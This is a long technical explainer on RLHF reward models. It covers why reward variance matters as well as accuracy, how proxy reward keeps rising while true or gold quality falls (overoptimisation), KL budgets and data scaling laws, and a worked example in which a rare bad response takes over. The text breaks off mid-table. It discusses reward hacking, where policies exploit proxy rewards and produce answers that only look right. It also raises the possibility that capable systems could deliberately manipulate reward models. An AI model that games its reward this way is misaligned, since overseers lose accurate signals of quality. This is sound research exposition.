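Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but in reinforcement learning, a policy learns faster when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues measured this spread as reward variance. They proved that training is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is.

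### Same ranking, different variance

For a given policy and prompt, reward variance is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy generates:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In the last expression, $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples, so reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses. Likely responses contribute most of that average.

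Suppose that a policy gives three answers to the question about boiling an egg, and that two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 49.9% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models rank the answers in the same order, so their accuracy is identical on any set of pairs. They also use the same range of scores, but the reward variance is 0.25 for A and only 0.004 for B, because most of B's range separates the vague answer from gibberish that the policy almost never writes.

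### Why the gradient shrinks

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. (Language models turn numbers into probabilities in the same way, one token at a time.) If $V$ is the mean reward, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

A training step moves each $\theta_y$ in proportion to this product. If the likely answers all score about the same, $V$ is close to their scores, so the second factor is small for each of them. An unlikely answer may score far from $V$, but its first factor is small. For the clear answer, the derivative is about 0.25 under model A and 0.006 under model B, so a training step with B raises that answer's $\theta_y$ about 40 times less.

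Since $\pi(y)^2$ is never larger than $\pi(y)$, the squared length of the whole gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla V\|^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}[r]$$

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved a weaker bound for real language models, which share parameters between responses. The length of the gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. This bound doesn't depend on the mean reward, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets almost no gradient. PPO has the same problem, and the standard optimiser, Adam, doesn't solve it. Adam rescales the gradient for a whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute little compared with the others.

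The 2023 paper reports many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the reward on those prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can still change the policy there because it learns from reference answers instead of the policy's own samples. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

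### The time needed for a fixed gain

A small gradient at the start would hardly matter if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues ruled this out in 2025 by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. If $t_\gamma$ is the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

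Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the outer average runs over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the true one, because a policy that has barely changed can't have improved much by any standard.

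In the egg example, the minimum training time under model B is about four times the minimum under model A. For policies as simple as this one, the researchers proved a stronger version that uses the inverse square root of the variance, which makes the ratio about eight. Both versions give only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. In the proof, such a model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. A model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can train the policy much faster if it scores one good response far above all the others. The full theorem covers nearly any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are generally worse.

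The best reward model also depends on the policy, because reward variance is computed on the policy's own responses. A reward model that separates good answers from excellent ones may give all of a weak policy's answers about the same low score. This dependence on the policy could contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

Best-of-n avoids the problem because models A and B would pick the same answer from any set of sampled answers. A perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n at every $n$.

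The theory simplifies training by assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The proofs of the two consequences also assume a separate parameter for every response.

### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 prompts, with labels from ArmoRM. The five differed in how many prompts had on-policy pairs, which are two responses sampled from the fine-tuned Pythia model. The other prompts had off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

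A sixth reward model was built to be perfectly accurate but have low variance. It was the gold model with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
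| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1 over a sample of 500 prompts with ten responses each. The variance column therefore shows roughly what share of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which the policy can't choose.

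Training on more on-policy pairs made the reward models more accurate on Pythia's responses and less accurate on UltraFeedback's. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the five reward models almost in reverse order of their accuracy on responses from the policy they were going to train.

The researchers then tuned the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in reward after one epoch, which in this software was half a pass through about 8,300 prompts.

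| Property of the reward model | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Gold reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy reward even raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

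The last row of the table makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves, and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction. For the simple policy in the egg example, with no KL penalty, the mean gold reward $V_G$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV_G}{dt}=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-V\big)\big(r_G(y)-V_G\big)$$

This is close to a covariance, so it grows with the spread of the proxy's scores and with how strongly they correlate with the gold scores.

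### How far the result holds

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. They also depend heavily on one model, which the researchers built to make the point. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the other five in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five which one mattered. Among them, higher on-policy accuracy went with larger proxy gains, and the correlation turns negative only when the sixth model is included. The result for off-policy accuracy depends less on the sixth model, because off-policy accuracy ranks the other five in nearly the reverse order of their proxy gains.

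The researchers repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Average of variance and accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
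| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of scores | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Variance predicted proxy gain well in most of these experiments, but it predicted gold gain only weakly except in the first. In the third, the five trained reward models had almost the same variance, so it could explain little of the difference in their gains. Variance and accuracy combined were a more reliable predictor.

These correlations also come from short runs of one epoch. In longer runs of six epochs, or three passes through the prompts, gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell, which is overoptimisation. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. A team that can train for longer therefore has more reason to choose accuracy over variance than the one-epoch correlations suggest.

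High reward variance helps little if the reward model is inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on six starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for all six, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy and never produced the largest gain in gold reward. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, it raised proxy reward by 0.90 and gold reward by 0.27, while RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised them by 0.74 and 0.32.

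These runs only modestly support the claim that different policies need different reward models. Among the three policies with about a billion parameters, a different reward model came first for each, though one of those wins was within the noise. The same reward model came first for all three policies with about three billion parameters.

### Follow-up experiments

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers gives stronger evidence for that claim. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tuned four small language models against 13 public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. One of the 13, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, ranked 82.8% of a sample of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. It raised gold reward more than any of the others when the policy was OLMo 2 1B. With Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, gold reward fell sharply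 under this reward model and rose under the other 12. Low variance slows learning but can't explain a fall, so it isn't the only reason a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the rejected response scored below the policy's average, because training tends to make such responses rarer anyway. This version usually predicted gold gain better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

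The same paper shows that reward variance measured only before training can wrongly predict which reward trains a policy faster. In one simulation, the best response scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy concentrates on it first. Nearly every sample then scores 0.8, so the variance collapses and progress stalls. Lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 reduces the starting variance but speeds up training, because the policy then moves straight to the best response.

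Other researchers use reward variance to decide what to train on. *MMR1* (2025), a project on multimodal reasoning, favours prompts with high reward variance, based on a proof that the expected improvement is at least proportional to that variance. *p1* (2026) applies the idea to searching for better system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. On ten competition mathematics problems, reward rose more in training when it varied more between system prompts. In *Learning from Failures* (2026), a controlled test with small policies, the gain over a fine-tuned policy also rose with reward variance. None of these results concerns how well a model writes.

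It is less clear how to give a reward model more variance. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the pattern of results didn't change. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between the scores of different responses, but they haven't tested this.

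GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, takes the difference between each response's score and the average score for its prompt, then divides it by the standard deviation of those scores. This strengthens the training signal when the scores are close together, but sometimes they should be close because the policy's answers are about equally good. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two widely used reward models give almost equal scores to images made from the same prompt, so dividing by the tiny spread magnifies meaningless differences. The image generator's proxy reward then keeps rising while its images get worse.

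## Average reward and true quality as optimisation continues

Mean reward rises during a working run of reinforcement learning because the training algorithm updates the policy to raise it. To find out whether the answers also improve, researchers have had people or a second reward model judge answers from a series of policies, each optimised further than the last.

### What a mean-reward curve can show

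The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing the loss. Suppose a reward model gives a policy's answers to cooking questions an average of 0.5 and its answers to tax questions an average of 5.5. Training on pairs gives no reason to think the tax answers are better. But if the share of tax questions in a batch rises from 50% to 70%, mean reward rises from 3.0 to 4.0 without any change in the policy. The useful quantity is therefore the change in mean reward on a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

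The unit is also partly a convention, because developers can rescale the scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting policy's responses, so one point equalled one standard deviation of those scores.

Mean reward would rise even if the scores were random. If each response got an independent random score with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 would raise mean reward by 1.03 and best-of-100 would raise it by 2.51, but the answers would be no better. A flat or falling curve is more informative because it points to a fault, such as a bad learning rate or a reward model with too little variance.

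Someone who compares two runs by mean reward can also pick the wrong one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They ran each task twice, once with the reward model alone and once with extra penalties for habits the reward model seemed to favour. They used an outside benchmark to estimate quality.

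| Task and training reward | Reward-model score late in training | Benchmark at its peak | Benchmark at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the run with the higher reward-model score had the lower benchmark score. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward-model score kept rising while its benchmark score fell from its peak. The scores of 1.00 and 12.19 can't be compared because the two tasks used different reward models. The benchmarks are also automatic measures, not readers' judgments, so the figures show only that the reward-model score diverged from an automatic measure the policy was not trained on.

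### What people thought of heavily optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues had already run the more direct test in 2020. They used PPO to train a range of summarising policies against one reward model, varying only the KL coefficient $\beta$, and asked human labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. In three of the project's runs with this reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold.

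The researchers could also calculate the win rates that the reward model predicted. With the reference summaries scored at zero, a policy whose summaries averaged 1 should win roughly 73% of comparisons against them, and one that averaged 3 should win roughly 95%.

Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more as the reward rose. With further optimisation, their preference for the summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted and then declined. Under the heaviest optimisation, reward and human preference were negatively correlated.

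The most heavily optimised policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a Reddit post about a landlord who wouldn't fix a fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work computer and looking for a job also contained "stubbornly postponees". The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but nobody would choose them over the references.

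OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the turning point in summarisation and similar projects at around 10 nats of reinforcement learning, but the figure varies. Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and labellers preferred both to the reference summaries. Those policies were trained against later reward models, fitted to about 65,000 comparisons, whereas the reward model in the optimisation experiment was fitted to about 47,000.

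The team also tried best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 2,048, using each of three reward models and, separately, ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. Overoptimisation can therefore also occur with rewards that aren't learned, and a better proxy can be optimised further before quality falls.

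This is still the best evidence from human judgements on the shape of the curve, but it comes from one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and one task, writing summaries of under 48 tokens.

### Measuring how much optimisation has taken place

Researchers usually compare such experiments by measuring the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence from the starting policy. The standard formula for this divergence under best-of-$n$ comes from a short calculation.

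Rank every response that the starting policy could write by its reward-model score, and let $u$ be the share of responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ responses falls below a value $v$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $v^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, and

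$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. The scores themselves have dropped out. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the starting policy whether the reward model is perfect or random, so KL divergence measures how much selection has taken place and not whether it helped.

The calculation assumes that the policy never writes the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a policy has two equally likely answers, and best-of-$n$ returns the worse one with probability $1/2^n$. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is close when repeats among the $n$ samples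 are unlikely, as they are with long answers. It overstates the divergence when the top-scoring response is likely to appear many times among the samples, which can happen with short factual answers and a large $n$.

Estimating quality at each $n$ takes one more device. Repeating best-of-1,000 many times would be wasteful, so researchers draw a single pool of $N$ responses and rank them by proxy score, from worst ($i=1$) to best ($i=N$). The response with rank $i$ is the best of a randomly chosen subset of size $n$ with probability

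$$w_i=\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result of best-of-$n$. In a pool of four responses with $n=2$, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The same pool works for every $n$ smaller than the pool, so one large sample yields the whole curve.

### The two formulas for gold reward

With a gold reward model in place of labellers, Gao and colleagues could trace the entire rise and fall for many proxies. They found that the curves are simplest when plotted against the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, then

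$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ is the gain per unit of distance early on, and $b$ sets how quickly this gain shrinks as distance increases.

The researchers found the formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which makes it harder to locate the peak in true quality from the reward curve.

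Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$,

$$R'(d)=a-2b\,d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R'(d)=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-$n$, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

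With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d^*=2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Solving $\log n-(n-1)/n=6.25$ gives $\log n\approx 7.25$ and $n\approx 1{,}400$.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples give 79% of the largest possible gain, and the other 1,384 add the remaining 21%. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping well short of it loses little. Under this formula, a policy at half the peak distance (a quarter of the peak divergence) always has three quarters of the peak gain. Overshooting also does little harm here, since the gain would not return to zero until 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples with best-of-$n$.

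Reinforcement learning is not naturally slowed in this way, and the position of its peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at 20 nats, but reducing $b$ by 10% moves it to 35 nats. A team would therefore need a very precise estimate of $b$ from the early part of a run to forecast when to stop.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues next varied one factor at a time. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted all proxy sizes, while $b$ fell as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore gave much the same results as a small one at the start of training, and its advantage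 appeared as the policy moved further from its starting point.

More data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The proxies' average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones.

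The researchers suspected that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. They tested this with best-of-1,000 sampling and described the supporting evidence as weak. If they are right, validation loss is a reasonable guide to robustness among reward models that share a design and a source of data, as they did in this experiment.

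A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

The effect of a given divergence depended on the optimisation method. In best-of-$n$, divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the policy needed far more divergence both to improve and to overoptimise. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward that still add to the divergence. A safe limit of 6 nats for best-of-$n$ is therefore a poor guide to where to stop PPO.

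When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labellers, who rated summaries from best-of-$n$ and PPO about equally at the same average reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Average reward may therefore be a better measure than KL divergence for comparing methods that use the same reward model, but it still can't show whether a policy has passed the peak.

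### The KL penalty as early stopping

Many teams rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy from overoptimising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. A team could have got the same result by training without the penalty and stopping sooner.

At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty earned a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward. A plot of mean proxy reward against divergence would therefore have made the penalised run look better, even though its answers were no better.

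The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy, which slowed the growth in divergence even when the explicit penalty was zero. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and the developers of several recent models have dropped it for tasks that a program can check. The paper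 adds that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a model judge. Early stopping has the same limitation, because a team must still know when to stop.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence a team allows, the attainable gain grows roughly as

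$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of all responses suitable, so $p$ stands for how far comparisons collected on some prompts carry over to others. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward. The tuned policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, so the result covers every possible reward model. Its expected gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

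$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. One bound comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality relates the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution $P$ to its behaviour under an old one $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]$$

Let $f$ be $t$ times the response's reward above average, where $t>0$. The reward is Gaussian under the starting policy, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

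The other bound comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. They give no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data brings an average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ Gaussian draws. The expected maximum of $m$ such draws grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which gives the term in $\log(1+2pM)$.

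The researchers also proved that a team can come close to this limit. The team picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks the whole set. Choosing the highest-ranked suitable response then gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, this guarantee is smaller than the limit by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ is large. A version of the result holds when the labels are noisy.

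To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, they fitted four curves of the form $\alpha+\gamma f(M)$ to the results from ten dataset sizes.

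| $f(M)$ | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

For all three proxy sizes, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variance with noise-free labels. When noise changed a third of the labels, the form explained 95% to 96%. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-$n$ with reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

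The experiment establishes that returns to data diminish sharply, but it is less decisive about whether they follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6, and the relationship between the two is nearly linear over that range. A statistical test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels but couldn't separate the curves for the smallest. The fits also include a free constant $\alpha$, which the theorem does not. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found diminishing returns too, with each doubling of their data raising reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, which is logarithmic growth.

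The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain from larger datasets may therefore come mostly from the variety of prompts. A team that adds comparisons on prompts it already has could see a different curve.

The theory suggests increasing the budget $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If $p$ were 1%, 10,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 4.6 nats, 100,000 would support 6.9 and a million would support 9.2. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds 2.3 nats. The first increase raises the attainable gain by 22% and the second by 15%. For best-of-$n$, where the divergence is close to $\log n-1$, this means raising $n$ in proportion to the number of comparisons.

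The rule is better for planning changes than for setting a limit from scratch, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. It also assumes an efficient optimiser. Even with $p=1$, it would allow only about 11 nats for the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, yet their final PPO policies did well at 14 and 18, presumably because part of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't affect reward. The main fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule only indirectly.

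The theorem doesn't predict a fall in quality, either. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, its limit stops rising, and for the ideal proxy in the proof, extra budget doesn't lower quality. Independent Gaussian errors wouldn't lower it either. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must come from another kind of error, in which proxies give high scores to responses without good grounds.

### A gold model is not a person

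All of these laws describe how one reward model's score changes when a policy optimises another's. Gao and colleagues give an example of how far these scores can be from human judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As $n$ increased, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers, among others.

| $n$ | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
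|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the proxy stopped selecting it after $n=10$. The gold model scored the pothole highest, so an experiment that treats this model as the truth would record best-of-30,000 as the best result on this prompt. Results on single prompts are erratic. Averaging over many prompts gives a much smoother trend because it removes random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that a gold model makes consistently.

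If the gold model and the proxy share a bias, such as scoring long answers higher, a policy that learns to write longer answers gains on both scores, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Real quality could then peak earlier than gold reward does. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer. The proxies in the 2026 experiment belonged to a different model family than the gold model, which probably reduces the shared bias, but both kinds of model learned from large amounts of similar text.

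Human labels are also an imperfect record of what people want. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a policy can learn to produce more answers like it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment can't detect this if it treats the labels as the truth. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in extending their laws to more capable systems.

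Human labellers' judgements, from the experiment with Reddit summaries, support only the general shape of the curve. These studies have no comparable human data on the coefficients, the square-root law or the effect of the KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues say the natural next steps for their own law are to test it with human preferences and in actual policy training.

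## Why the gap opens and what fills it

Reward can keep rising while true quality falls because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the preference data. The reward model had few examples of these to learn from, so it scores some too high and others too low. Training reinforces the overrated responses and suppresses the underrated ones, so the policy increasingly produces responses whose scores are too high.

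### How a rare bad answer takes over

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Tuning multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If a response scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and of about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

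Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies this formula to a prompt with three possible responses. The reward model's score is 60% quality (the probability that the response is acceptable) and 40% a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data.

| Response | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
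| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before tuning, this reward model looks accurate. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.88 over the policy's responses, and it orders 92% of pairs of different responses correctly. All its mistakes involve the bad response, which appears in only 4% of random pairs. Gans gives the mean quality at the start and in the limit of hard optimisation, and the formula gives the values in between.

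| $\beta$ | Good | Middling | Bad | Mean reward | Mean quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
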